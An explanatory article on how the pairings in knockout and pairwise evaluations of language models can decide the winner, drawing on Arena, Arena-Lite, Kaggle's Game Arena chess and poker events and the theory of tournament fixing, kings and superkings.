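# Fixing the bracket in pairwise model evaluations, and how far seeding rules prevent it

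## Pairwise model evaluation, knockout brackets and who sets the pairings

Pairwise evaluation ranks AI models by combining the results of many comparisons between two models. In one common version, two models answer the same question and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better answer. In another, two models play a game such as chess, and the rules determine the winner. The method suits large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because much of what people ask of them has no single right answer.

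Whoever sets the pairings has little to choose when every model meets every other equally often. In a knockout, or single-elimination tournament, the loser of each match is out and the last model left wins, so the choice of pairings can decide the winner. Computer scientists who study voting and sport call exploiting this "tournament fixing". A developer that runs a knockout with its own model in the field has an obvious incentive to fix the pairings, and so does a company that sponsors a knockout. How much either could do depends on the format and on which parts of the schedule it controls.

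### From comparisons to scores

The raw material of any ranking is a win table, a list saying for every pair of models which would win, or with what probability. Ten models make 45 pairs, which is more than most readers want to look at, so evaluators usually boil the table down to one number per model. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant a single strength score and derives every win probability from the difference between two scores. Son, Oh and colleagues, in *Arena-Lite*, write it this way, with R for a model's score:

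P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or a probability of about 0.91. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports chess scores for two OpenAI models, 1009 for o3 and 933 for GPT-5.2. The 76-point gap gives o3 a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−76/400)), which is about 1/1.65, or 0.61. Over a hundred games, o3 should take about 61 points, with a draw counting as half a point.

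A program searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model's score to zero.

Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model to turn a rating gap into an expected result. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after every game, by more when the result is a surprise, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once and ignores their order. Evaluators often report Bradley–Terry scores on the 400-point Elo scale and call them Elo ratings.

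A rating that gives each model a single number can't represent a cycle, in which three or more models beat each other in a circle. If A scores above B and B above C, the formula gives A a better than even chance of beating C, whatever happened when A and C met. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for cycles in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles that eight models play at a time, by counting which model did better than which across 31,472 games. The full data contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two each on average. So some cycles are artefacts of small samples and disappear with more games. These results cover only one game, though, and the same team's poker results, discussed below, are less orderly.

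### Formats in use

A round robin compares every model with every other, which takes n(n−1)/2 pairings for n models, or 28 for a field of eight. A knockout is attractive because it needs only seven matches for the same field, but most pairs are never compared.

A knockout's bracket sets who meets whom in round one and which winners meet later. Organisers who have some idea of the entrants' strength usually name seeds, top-ranked entrants whom the rules keep apart until late rounds. The most common rule puts the top two seeds in opposite halves of the bracket, so that they can only meet in the final. The rule is meant to stop the two best entrants from knocking each other out early. As a side effect, it restricts anyone who wants to arrange the bracket for other reasons.

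Arena, the best-known pairwise ranking of language models, has no bracket and does not eliminate models. On its website, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for one. According to Son and colleagues, the platform then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the accumulated votes. The platform decides which two models each visitor sees, and it need not show all pairs equally often.

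Votes from people are slow and expensive to collect, so Son and colleagues propose Arena-Lite to get a similar ranking from a model acting as judge. It runs a complete knockout for every prompt in a test set. The program pads the list of models with empty places until its length is a power of two, shuffles the list at random for each prompt, splits it into halves and plays the matches. A model paired with an empty place advances automatically. The program then pools the results of all the matches and fits Bradley–Terry scores, so the final ranking does not depend on which model won the most knockouts. For the 19 models and 500 prompts in the main experiment, this takes 9,000 judgements, compared with 85,500 for a round robin on every prompt.

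The gain in accuracy over the usual practice, which compares every model's answer with one fixed reference answer, is small. With GPT-4o as judge and all 500 prompts, Arena-Lite's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.970 with Arena's (1 would mean the same order), against 0.964 for the reference method. With 250 prompts the reference method was slightly ahead, 0.963 to 0.960. Son and colleagues list the randomness of the brackets as a limitation and suggest cleverer matchmaking as future work. But the randomness helps guard against manipulation. A lucky bracket affects only one prompt out of 500, and cleverer matchmaking would return control over the pairings to whoever designs it.

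Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, use a knockout to grade answers to a single question, rather than to compare models. In each round, the method pairs the surviving answers at random, a judge model marks both answers in each pair, and the answer with the higher mark advances. An answer's final grade is the average of all its marks. Across two datasets, university exam questions and machine translations, the method raised the average correlation with human graders from 0.405 to 0.475. In one case, with the largest judge on translations, the correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268.

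The paper's text describes random pairings in every round, but the pseudocode in the appendix pairs consecutive answers in the list and contains no shuffle. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, the order of the input file would determine the bracket, and whoever prepared the file would have set the pairings, perhaps without noticing.

The Swiss system, used in chess tournaments, lies between a round robin and a knockout. Everyone plays several rounds, and in each round players meet opponents with the same number of wins so far. *LLM Swiss Round* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this system to scores that models have already earned on ordinary benchmarks. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance's AI laboratory, but none of the 29 models they ranked are ByteDance's. The contest has 12 rounds covering 38 benchmarks, and in each match they look up which of two models did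 better on that round's tests. Pairing is random among models with equal records, and an optional rule removes one or two of the lowest scorers after each round. Since a match only requires looking up existing scores, they simulate the contest 100,000 times and average the wins, which removes almost all the luck of the pairings.

Liu and colleagues chose the order of the rounds themselves, with general knowledge first, then instruction following, and coding and tool use near the end. Averaging cannot remove the effect of that choice. They present the method as a way to avoid subjective weights for different benchmarks. Yet once models can drop out, a bad early round hurts a model more than a bad late one, and they accept that their order gives basic skills a "higher implied weight". They argue that a model that cannot follow instructions will not manage complex tasks either. That may be right,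 but the order is still the organiser's judgement, and it affects the results even when the draw is perfectly random.

### The Kaggle chess exhibition of August 2025

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a public knockout chess tournament between models from competing developers on 5–7 August 2025. The tournament launched Kaggle's Game Arena site, which has no connection with Arena. Chess.com listed the eight entrants in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025): Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, Grok 4 from xAI, DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was Kaggle's partner in the launch, so Google hosted and co-organised a tournament in which it had developed two of the eight entrants.

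Kaggle took the seeds from its own preliminary testing. According to *2025 Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament* (2025), Chess.com's discussion thread for the event, top-ranked models were to face lower-ranked ones, and the two highest seeds could not meet before the final. Each match was a best-of-four, with a sudden-death game at 2–2. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition pairings* (2025) has the first round:

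- o4-mini against DeepSeek R1
- Kimi K2 against o3
- Gemini 2.5 Pro against Claude 4 Opus
- Grok 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash

*Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each won their quarter-final 4–0. In the semi-finals, o3 beat o4-mini 4–0 and Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 then beat Grok 4 4–0 in the final, its third clean sweep in a row, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place (Chess.com, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*).

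The bracket put OpenAI's two models in one half and Google's two in the other, so neither company could have supplied both finalists. To reach the final, o3 had to eliminate OpenAI's other model. Google could not have used this bracket to arrange an all-Gemini final. One of the hosts' models finished third, and the other lost in the first round.

The knockout was also a poor guide to strength while it lasted. Grok 4 had looked unstoppable up to the semi-finals, according to Pinhata, who is quoted in the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*, but it lost its queen repeatedly in the final. Google never meant the bracket to produce the official ranking. Its post announcing the event, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, called the knockout matches "fun" and said that the leaderboard would come from a round robin with over a hundred matches between each pair. The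 organisers later spoke of "40+ matches per pairing", in a statement reprinted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025), which is well short of the number promised but still about ten times as many games as in a knockout match.

The organisers estimated o3 at 1686 and Grok 4 at 1395 on the human rating scale, so the all-play-all put the two finalists in the same order as the final had. With a gap of 291 points, o3 should score about 84% per game. Ignoring draws and treating games as independent, Grok 4 would win a best-of-four against o3, including sudden death, about 3% of the time. This figure is rough because the ratings are estimates, but it suggests that the stronger model will almost always win a match of this length between models this far apart. That predictability would help a fixer plan the bracket.

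### Poker in February 2026

Game Arena's second knockout was in heads-up (two-player) poker. According to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), the top eight models on the poker leaderboard would start on 2 February, play semi-finals on the 3rd and finish on the 4th, when the full leaderboard would first be made public. The organisers therefore had at least a provisional ranking of the entrants, which the audience lacked, before the first match.

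For the round robin behind that leaderboard, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play 20,000 hands per pair, 900,000 in all. They dealt each set of cards twice with the seats swapped so that luck would largely cancel, and measured success in big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) won per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 led with 46.6, followed by o3 with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1. GPT-5.2 was also the only model with a winning record against every opponent, taking between 57% and 76% of its matches against each.

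Lower in the ranking, total winnings and head-to-head results diverge. Grok 4 was third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It built its total by winning large amounts from weak players, above all GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, at −94.9, but still won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In a knockout, players advance by winning matches, regardless of margin. An organiser acting in good faith could seed the field by winnings, which would give Grok 4 a high seed that its head-to-head record does not support.

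Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that the bracketed tournaments are for public communication and that all their analysis is based on the round robin. Giving every pair the same number of games wastes computing on lopsided matches, so they propose changing the round robin to use a scheduler that would give more games to pairs whose order is still in doubt. The statistical case for this is good, but it would replace a fixed schedule, which leaves an organiser nothing to decide, with one that depends on a rule that somebody has to choose.

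### Four kinds of control

"Controlling the schedule" covers several powers that need not lie in the same hands.

An organiser who chooses the entrants can influence the result before any pairings are set. If the favourite (the model the developer wants to win, not necessarily the strongest) has a rival it cannot beat, the organiser can leave that rival out or, less conspicuously, invite a third model that tends to beat the rival.

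Whoever produces the ranking that the seeding rule uses controls the seeds. In the chess exhibition, Kaggle produced the ranking from its own internal tests. Even an honest organizer can change the seeds by choosing what to rank by. In the poker results, ranking by winnings would give different seeds from ranking by opponents beaten.

The draw fills the places that the seeding rule leaves open. If the rule fixes every place in an eight-model bracket, for instance by pairing the first seed with the eighth, the second with the seventh and so on, the seeds alone determine the bracket. If the rule only separates the top two seeds, whoever places the other six models still controls much of the bracket.

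An organiser who draws the bracket after seeing the models' pairwise results can calculate how the pairings are likely to affect the outcome, instead of guessing. For the chess exhibition, the order of events is not quite clear. Kaggle ran its preliminary tests before the seeding, and Google wrote of the event, "We selected a sample from the matches for this exhibition." This could mean that the streamed games came from a larger set that the models had already played, in which case the organisers could have known the results when they made the selection. It could also mean only that the exhibition pairings were a subset of those in the round robin.

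Who holds these powers varies with the setting:

| | In-house comparison | Sponsored event | Public arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | The developer | The organiser, who may be a developer | Developers offer models, the platform accepts them |
| Seeds | The developer | Whoever runs the preliminary tests | None |
| Draw | The developer, or its random-number generator | The organiser | The platform picks each pair |
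| Timing | The developer | The organiser, until the bracket is public | No single draw, since pairing goes on while results come in |

In an in-house comparison, the developer controls everything, and can even rerun a random draw after seeing the winner, a power the table does not show. Arena-Lite's shuffle protects readers against a bad bracket on one prompt, but not against a developer that repeats the whole evaluation and publishes the run it likes best.

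Sponsored events are harder to generalise about. A company that only pays for the prizes may hold none of the four. Google in August 2025 was at the other extreme, because its own subsidiary did the testing and the seeding. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls Game Arena "an independent, public benchmarking platform". "Public" is fair, since the code for the games is open to inspection, but "independent" is harder to reconcile with the platform's ownership. None of this is evidence that anyone fixed a bracket, and a company rigging the rankings for itself would be unlikely to publish the poker leaderboard, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished eighth of ten.

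An outside developer on a public arena has the least control over pairings. It chooses which models to offer and when, but the platform chooses which opponent they face on a visitor's next prompt. There is no bracket to publish in advance that outsiders could use to hold the platform to a plan.

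## How the choice of bracket can decide the winner

The draw can change the winner of a knockout when the entrants' results contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a weaker model, D, loses to all three. Four models have three possible brackets, one for each opponent D could meet in round one. If D meets A, B beats C in the other match and A beats B in the final. If D meets B, C beats A and loses the final to B. If D meets C, A beats B and loses the final to C. The model that meets D in round one wins the knockout in every case, so an organiser who knows these results and makes the draw can pick any of the three as champion.

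With eight or more models the effect of the draw is harder to see, and some favourites are beyond help.

### The tournament fixing problem

The tournament fixing problem is to decide, given a win table and a favourite, whether there is a bracket that the favourite wins. In the basic version, the table lists one certain winner for every pair. Real models sometimes lose to opponents they usually beat, so a fix can fail. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022), in *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, call a player who wins under at least one bracket a knockout winner. The name is a little misleading, since a knockout winner may lose under almost every bracket.

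Theorists usually assume that the number of models, n, is a power of two, so that every model plays in round one. The same theory covers other field sizes, because a bye can be treated as a match against a dummy player who always loses, as Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2018) do in *Fixing balanced knockout and double elimination tournaments*. Arena-Lite's empty places work the same way.

There are n! ways to write n models into the n places of a bracket, but many of them describe the same bracket, because swapping the two sides of a match doesn't change who plays whom. A knockout has n − 1 matches, and each offers one such swap, so the number of different brackets is

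n! / 2^(n−1)

There are 3 possible brackets for four models, 315 for eight and 638,512,875 for sixteen. The entry for this sequence in the online encyclopedia OEIS, *Number of meaningfully different ways to design a neutral single-elimination tournament*, calculates the count from the two halves of the bracket. Eight models can be split into two halves in 35 ways, and each half of four has three brackets, so the total is 35 × 3 × 3 = 315. For the 128 players in the Wimbledon men's singles, Aziz and colleagues put the number at about 2.27 × 10^177.

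A program can try all 315 brackets for eight models instantly, and the 638 million for sixteen are still manageable. Trying every bracket becomes impractical with many more models. Deciding whether any bracket lets a chosen model win is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every win table. Much of the research therefore looks for patterns in the table that guarantee a winning bracket exists and provide a fast way to build it.

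### Favourites that no bracket can help

If one model beats all the others, it wins every bracket. There is always such a model when results follow a strict order of strength, so the draw then affects only which other models reach the later rounds. Given its head-to-head record at poker, GPT-5.2 would have won a knockout under any bracket if every match had gone to the model that usually wins it.

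Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* that a favourite that would lose to at least one other model can win the knockout only if it is part of a cycle. Let x be the favourite, the a's the models it beats, and the b's the models that beat it. If some a beats some b, then x, that a and that b form a cycle. So if x is in no cycle, only another b can eliminate a b, and one of the b's wins the knockout however the organiser arranges the matches.

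The favourite also has to win once in every round. Each round halves the field, so n models take log2 n rounds, which is three rounds for eight models and four for sixteen. A model never meets the same opponent twice, so the favourite must be able to beat at least log2 n different models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a first check because it rules out some favourites without any search.

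All but the first of those log2 n opponents must win matches before they meet x. In a field of eight, x's semi-final opponent must have won one match, and its opponent in the final must have won two to get through the other half of the bracket, which has four models. An organiser can therefore plan backwards from the final, looking for a model that x beats and that can win the other half, preferably one containing the rivals that x can't beat.

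### An eight-model example

Take a favourite x and seven other models with these results:

- x beats a1, a2, a3 and a4, and loses to b1, b2 and b3.
- a1 beats all three b's, as well as a2, a3 and a4.
- Each b beats a2, a3 and a4.
- The b's form a cycle, in which b1 beats b2, b2 beats b3 and b3 beats b1.
- a2, a3 and a4 form another cycle, in which a2 beats a3, a3 beats a4 and a4 beats a2.

a1 beats six opponents, each b beats five, x beats four, and a2, a3 and a4 beat one each, so x would come fifth in a round robin. It can still win the knockout, but only if a2, a3 and a4 are the other three in its half of the bracket.

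The proof starts with the final. x loses to every b, so it can only win the final against one of the a's. That a must have won two matches to get there. a2, a3 and a4 can each beat only one opponent, so x's opponent must be a1, and a1 must have come through the other half. If there were a b in x's half, a b would win that half, because only a1 or another b can beat a b and a1 is in the other half. So the other three places in x's half must go to a2, a3 and a4.

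Conversely, x wins every bracket with this split. In its first two matches, x beats whichever of the three weak a's it meets. It then beats a1 in the final, since a1 beats everyone in the other half.

The matches in each half can be arranged in three ways, so x wins in 3 × 3 = 9 of the 315 brackets, or 1 in 35. Counting the sets of three models that could share x's half gives the same figure, since there are 35 and x wins with only one of them.

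One of the nine brackets runs as follows:

| Round | Half with x | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| One | x beats a2; a3 beats a4 | a1 beats b1; b2 beats b3 |
| Two | x beats a3 | a1 beats b2 |
| Final | x beats a1 | |

x never meets a b. a1 removes b1 and b2, b2 has already removed b3, and x only has to beat a1 at the end. To a spectator, the result would look impressive, because x beats the strongest model in the field in the final. The bracket doesn't look obviously suspicious either, apart from the weak models gathered in one half.

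Aziz and colleagues point out that the number of brackets a player wins also gives its chance of winning under a random draw. This example is small enough to count by hand. Player a1 loses only to x, so it wins every bracket in which they don't meet. They meet in round one in 45 brackets and in round two in another 45. One of the three b's wins each of these 90 brackets, so by symmetry each b wins 30. In nine more brackets, a1 and x meet in the final, and these are the only brackets x wins.

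| Model | Opponents beaten | Brackets won, of 315 | Chance under a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 6 | 216 | 68.6% |
| b1, b2, b3 (each) | 5 | 30 | 9.5% |
| x | 4 | 9 | 2.9% |
| a2, a3, a4 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Whoever controls the draw could thus raise x's chance of winning from 2.9% to 100%, if every match goes as the table predicts. Five of the eight models are knockout winners, so most developers with a model in this field could gain from making the draw. The other three models beat too few opponents to win under any bracket.

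x can also be useful to somebody else. A developer whose favourite was b1 would want a1 out of the way, and x is the only model that can do it. The organiser could pair x with a1 in round one, and have b2 eliminate b3, the one remaining rival that beats b1. b1 then wins, since it beats everyone left.

### Kings that beat half the field

In the example, x can't beat any of the three b's, but it succeeds because it beats a1, which beats all of them. A model is called a king if, for every rival it loses to, it beats a third model that beats that rival. The third model can differ from rival to rival.

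Being a king is not enough by itself to have a winning bracket. Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, proved that it is enough if the king also beats at least n/2 of the other models. The proof is a recipe for pairing the models one round at a time, so it also gives the organiser the bracket. As before, the a's are the models x beats and the b's are those that beat x. In each round the organiser does the following:

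1. Pair b's with a's that beat them. Keep going until no unpaired a beats any unpaired b.
2. Pair x with one of the unpaired a's.
3. Pair the remaining b's with each other. If one is left over, pair it with an unpaired a.
4. Pair the remaining a's with each other.

If no b's remain in the field, x beats everyone left, so any bracket will do for the remaining rounds. Otherwise the proof has to show that the organiser can always carry out these steps, and that in the halved field x is still a king and still beats at least half of the players.

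The steps never run out of a's. There are at least n/2 a's and at most n/2 − 1 b's, and each pair in step 1 uses one of each, so at least one a is left for x to play. After step 2, an even number of models remains unpaired. If the number of b's among them is odd, the number of a's is odd too, so at least one a is left to play the leftover b in step 3.

x also remains a king. Any b that survives the round must have been unpaired after step 1, since the b's that step 1 did pair have all lost. Because x was a king, some a beats this surviving b. That a can't have been unpaired too, or step 1 would have put the two together. So it was in one of the pairs from step 1, where it won, and it is still in the field to help x in later rounds.

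The last point is the number of a's that survive. Write |A| for the number of a's before the round and k for the number of pairs in step 1. k is at least 1, because x is a king and there is at least one b for some a to beat. All k of those a's advance. One other a loses to x, at most one loses to a leftover b, and the rest play each other, with half of them advancing. The number of survivors, rounded down to a whole number, is

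(|A| + k − 1) / 2

Since k is at least 1 and |A| is at least n/2, this is at least n/4, which is half of the n/2 models in the next round. The organiser can repeat the steps until two models are left. At that point x beats at least one of the two, which must be its opponent.

In the eight-model example, step 1 can make only one pair, because a1 is the only a that beats any b. If the organiser pairs a1 with b1 and x with a2, b2 has to play b3 and a3 has to play a4. The survivors are a1, x, b2 and a3. In round two the organiser pairs a1 with b2 and x with a3, which gives the bracket played through above. Trying all 315 brackets would also have found it, but the recipe needs only a few steps even with a thousand models.

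The theorem also implies that a model with the most wins in a round robin has a winning bracket in a knockout, even if it ties with others for the most wins. Let T be such a model, and let b be any model that beats it. If b also beat every model that T beats, b would have more wins than T, because it also beats T. So T must beat some model that beats b, which makes T a king. T also has at least n/2 wins, because the average is (n − 1)/2 and wins come in whole numbers.

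*Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015) extended this guarantee to other ways of naming the best player from a win table. One method finds the order that contradicts the fewest results and picks the model at the top. Another ranks models by how many matches they would win in a long series where the winner stays on to meet a random challenger. The top model by either method is a king that beats at least half the field. When these methods disagree about which model is best, an organiser can make any of their top models win by choosing the bracket. The guarantee doesn't cover rankings by margin, such as the poker leaderboard's ranking by total winnings.

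### When a king beats fewer than half

Vassilevska Williams also showed that n/2 is the lowest number of wins that guarantees a king a winning bracket. Suppose the eight-model example has a fourth b in place of a4, and this b also beats x, a2 and a3 and loses to a1. x is still a king, but it now beats three models instead of four. Only a1 or another b can eliminate a b, so for x to win, a1 would have to win a section of the bracket containing all four b's. That section would need at least five models, but half of the bracket holds only four, so x has no winning bracket. The same argument works in larger fields, where a single a would have to share half of the bracket with n/2 b's.

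A king with fewer than n/2 wins may still be able to win some bracket, depending on the other results. Suppose a4 beats x in the original example, with every other result unchanged. x then has only three wins, the minimum needed to win a bracket of eight. It can still win if it starts against a2 while a3 knocks out a4, and if a1 and the b's fill the other half as before. That half can be arranged in three ways, so x wins 3 of the 315 brackets. For a king below the threshold, the organiser therefore has to look at who beats whom, because the number of wins alone doesn't show whether a winning bracket exists.

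In 2015 Kim and Vassilevska Williams published an incorrect lemma about when these kings have a winning bracket. They claimed that a king has one if the number of a's plus the largest number of b's that different a's could eliminate at the same time in round one is greater than n/2. Liu, Peng and colleagues found an eight-player table that meets this condition but gives the king no winning bracket.

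In their table, x beats a1, a2 and a3 and loses to b1, b2, b3 and b4. Within each group, the lower number beats the higher. Between the groups, a1 beats b3 and b4, a2 beats b2, a3 beats b1, and the b's win every other match. Three a's can beat three different b's in round one, so the total in the lemma is 3 + 3 = 6, which is above 4. Even so, no bracket lets x win. It needs three wins and can beat only the three a's, so it has to meet all of them. Two of the a's must therefore be in x's half with one b, which x's semi-final opponent beats in round one. The third a has to win the other half by beating two of the remaining three b's. Neither a2 nor a3 can do this, since each beats only one b. Nor can a1, because any three b's include b1 or b2, and the lowest-numbered of the three beats a1 and the other two b's.

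Pairing all three a's with b's in round one would not help either, because x would then have to play the fourth b and would lose. Vassilevska Williams's theorem for kings with n/2 wins still holds, because there the a's outnumber the b's and one is always free to play x.

Liu, Peng and colleagues prove a replacement result that covers only tables in which neither the a's nor the b's contain a cycle among themselves. In such tables, a king x has a winning bracket if every b has fewer than twice as many wins as x. Their eight-player table just misses this condition because b1 has six wins, exactly twice x's three.

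### Superkings

A favourite that beats far fewer than n/2 models can still win some bracket if it beats enough models that can eliminate its rivals. A superking is a model that, for every model b it loses to, beats at least log2 n models that beat b. In a field of eight, this means at least three such intermediaries against every b. The x of the main example is not a superking, because its only intermediary is a1.

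Vassilevska Williams proved that every superking has a winning bracket, however few models it beats. The construction is simpler than for other kings. The organiser pairs the superking x with any a, then matches as many b's as possible with other a's that beat them, and pairs everyone else arbitrarily. If a b survives the round, every a that beats it, apart from the a that lost to x, must have eliminated another b, or the organiser could have added one more such match. Those a's all advance, so the surviving b has lost at most one of the log2 n a's that beat it. That leaves the log2 n − 1 that the definition requires in a field half the size, so x is still a superking in the next round. When two models remain, x must beat the other one, because there is no third model that could lose to x and beat its opponent.

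Sixteen models show how weak a superking can look. Let x beat only four models, a1 to a4, and lose to the other eleven, and let each of the four a's beat all eleven b's. Since log2 16 is 4, x is a superking. The organiser can then run the knockout like this:

- In round one, x beats a1. a2, a3 and a4 each eliminate a b, and the other eight b's play each other. The survivors are x, three a's and four b's.
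- In round two, x beats a2. a3 and a4 each eliminate a b, and the last two b's play each other, leaving x, two a's and one b.
- In the semi-finals, x beats a3 and a4 beats the b. x then wins the final against a4.

If the b's are evenly matched, each has six wins, five against other b's and one against x. The a's have at least eleven wins each. With only four wins, x would finish last in a round robin of the sixteen models, but it can still win a knockout. It beats all four a's, and they beat all the b's, so the organiser can arrange the bracket so that x meets one a in each round while the other a's knock out the b's that would otherwise reach it.

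Such a table is extreme, since a real model that beat the top four would usually beat some of the others as well. But a model that ranks low overall can still win through a favourable draw, so a check for rigged brackets that considered only strong favourites would miss this case.

### Mixed cases, and favourites that are not kings

Rivals in a real field may differ, with some vulnerable to many of the favourite's intermediaries and others to only one. Kim and colleagues proved a theorem that allows for this. A king x has a winning bracket if the organiser can sort all the b's into up to three groups, as follows:

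- a group with fewer members than there are a's
- a group in which every member loses to at least log2 n of the a's
- a group in which no member has more wins than x

Any of the groups may be empty. If every b is in the group that must be smaller than the number of a's, the result is the theorem on kings with n/2 wins. If every b is in the group that loses to log2 n of the a's, it is the theorem on superkings. If no b has more wins than x, it is another of Vassilevska Williams's theorems, which can apply to a favourite with only about n/3 wins. The recipe is nearly the same as before, with the a's first eliminating as many members of the size-limited group as they can. Any a's still free then eliminate other b's where they can.

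A favourite can win without being a king. Suppose x beats a1 to a4 and loses to b1, b2 and c. All four a's beat both b's, while c beats the a's and b2 and loses only to b1. x isn't a king, since none of the models it beats can beat c. It can still win if the first round pairs x with a1, a2 with a3, a4 with b2, and b1 with c. Then b1 eliminates c, and a4 beats b2 and then b1. x beats a1, then the winner of a2 against a3, and finally a4. Suksompong, in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice* (2021), uses the term 3-king for a model that can reach every other one through a chain of at most three wins. Here x reaches c because x beats a4, a4 beats b1 and b1 beats c.

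Kim and colleagues give conditions under which a 3-king has a winning bracket, and this example meets them: x beats at least half the field, every a beats every b, and there are at least as many b's as models like c that no a beats. Few real tables are likely to satisfy the condition that every a beats every b.

Without such conditions, long chains are unreliable. According to Suksompong's survey, a 3-king may have no winning bracket even when it beats n − 3 models, all but two of the others. For example, suppose x loses only to b and c, only b beats c, only a1 beats b, and a1 loses to everyone except b. If a1 meets b in round one, b goes out and no remaining model can beat c. If a1 meets any other model in round one, a1 goes out and no remaining model can beat b. In a field of sixteen, x beats thirteen of its fifteen rivals and still loses under all 638,512,875 brackets, whereas the superking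 that came last in its round robin beat only four rivals but had a winning bracket.

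## What a developer needs for the fix to work

In every example so far, each pair had one certain winner, the cycles fell where they helped the fix, and the organiser knew the whole win table before making the draw. Real comparisons of language models are harder to fix, because many matches are close to coin tosses and a good share of the cycles in published results would probably disappear with more votes. Finding a winning bracket is a hard problem in theory, but with eight or sixteen models it is the easiest part of the fix.

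### Cycles between single answers

Much of the research on cycles measures how consistent a judge model is. Researchers show the judge a set of items two at a time and then check every triple of items. A triple is transitive if its three results fit an order, and cyclic otherwise. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would still produce 75% transitive triples on average, since only two of the eight possible sets of results for a triple are cyclic.

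Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used knockout tournaments to choose which of a model's eight answers to a problem to submit. Five verifiers voted on each match, each a judge model prompted to assess one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. Guan and Du checked all the triples of answers for each verifier separately and found that 89–98% were transitive, depending on the verifier and the judge model used.

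A developer can still fix the bracket when the table is that orderly. The eight-model example has 56 triples, and only five are cyclic: the three b's, the three weak a's, and the three triples made up of x, a1 and one b. The other 91% are transitive, yet the draw alone can make x the winner. A fixer needs a cycle in the right place, and the overall rate of transitivity doesn't show where the cycles are.

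For a bigger table there is no need to list the cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula of Kendall and Smith that needs only each item's number of wins, s:

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all n items

The first term counts all triples, and the second counts the transitive ones. Every transitive triple has one item that beats the other two, and an item with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. For the eight-model example, the formula gives 56 − (15 + 3 × 10 + 6) = 5.

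The cycles Guan and Du found may not be real, either. Suppose the answers have a strict order of quality and a verifier gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A triple looks cyclic if the verifier gets only the best-against-worst pair wrong, or if it gets only that pair right. The two probabilities add up to e(1 − e). Error rates between about 2% and 13% would therefore produce the whole range from 98% down to 89%, even if there were no real cycles.

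Verifiers that are each perfectly consistent can still produce cyclic matches when they vote. If three verifiers rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Guan and Du's figure describes individual verifiers, but a majority vote decides each match.

They also tested the effect of the draw by redrawing each bracket at random five times. With GPT-5.2's answers to problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest, the share of correct winners ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%, among the widest ranges they saw. They say the draw matters little because several of the eight answers are often correct, so if one gets an unlucky draw, another can still win. A developer with a single favourite has no other entry to fall back on. An organiser who picks the bracket can also do much better than the best of five random draws.

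### Cycles between models

When evaluators compare models, a cycle on one prompt may disappear once they pool results from many prompts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines cycles separately for each instruction and includes near-misses, such as A beating B, B beating C and A only tying with C. Its triples range from models far apart on a public leaderboard (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B) to close ones (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4). Pokharel and colleagues, summarising this and several other studies, write that such inconsistencies are more common between items of similar quality and with weaker judges. Noise would produce the same pattern, since judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

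Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, compared 20 models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks in eight categories. They used GPT-5.2 to write four paraphrases of each question. Two judges, GPT-5 and the smaller M-Prometheus-14B, then each compared all 190 pairs of models on every version, which gave 400 win tables per judge. The more short cycles a table contained, the further its ranking tended to be from Arena's. With GPT-5 as judge, dropping the half of the tables with the most short cycles cut the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse.

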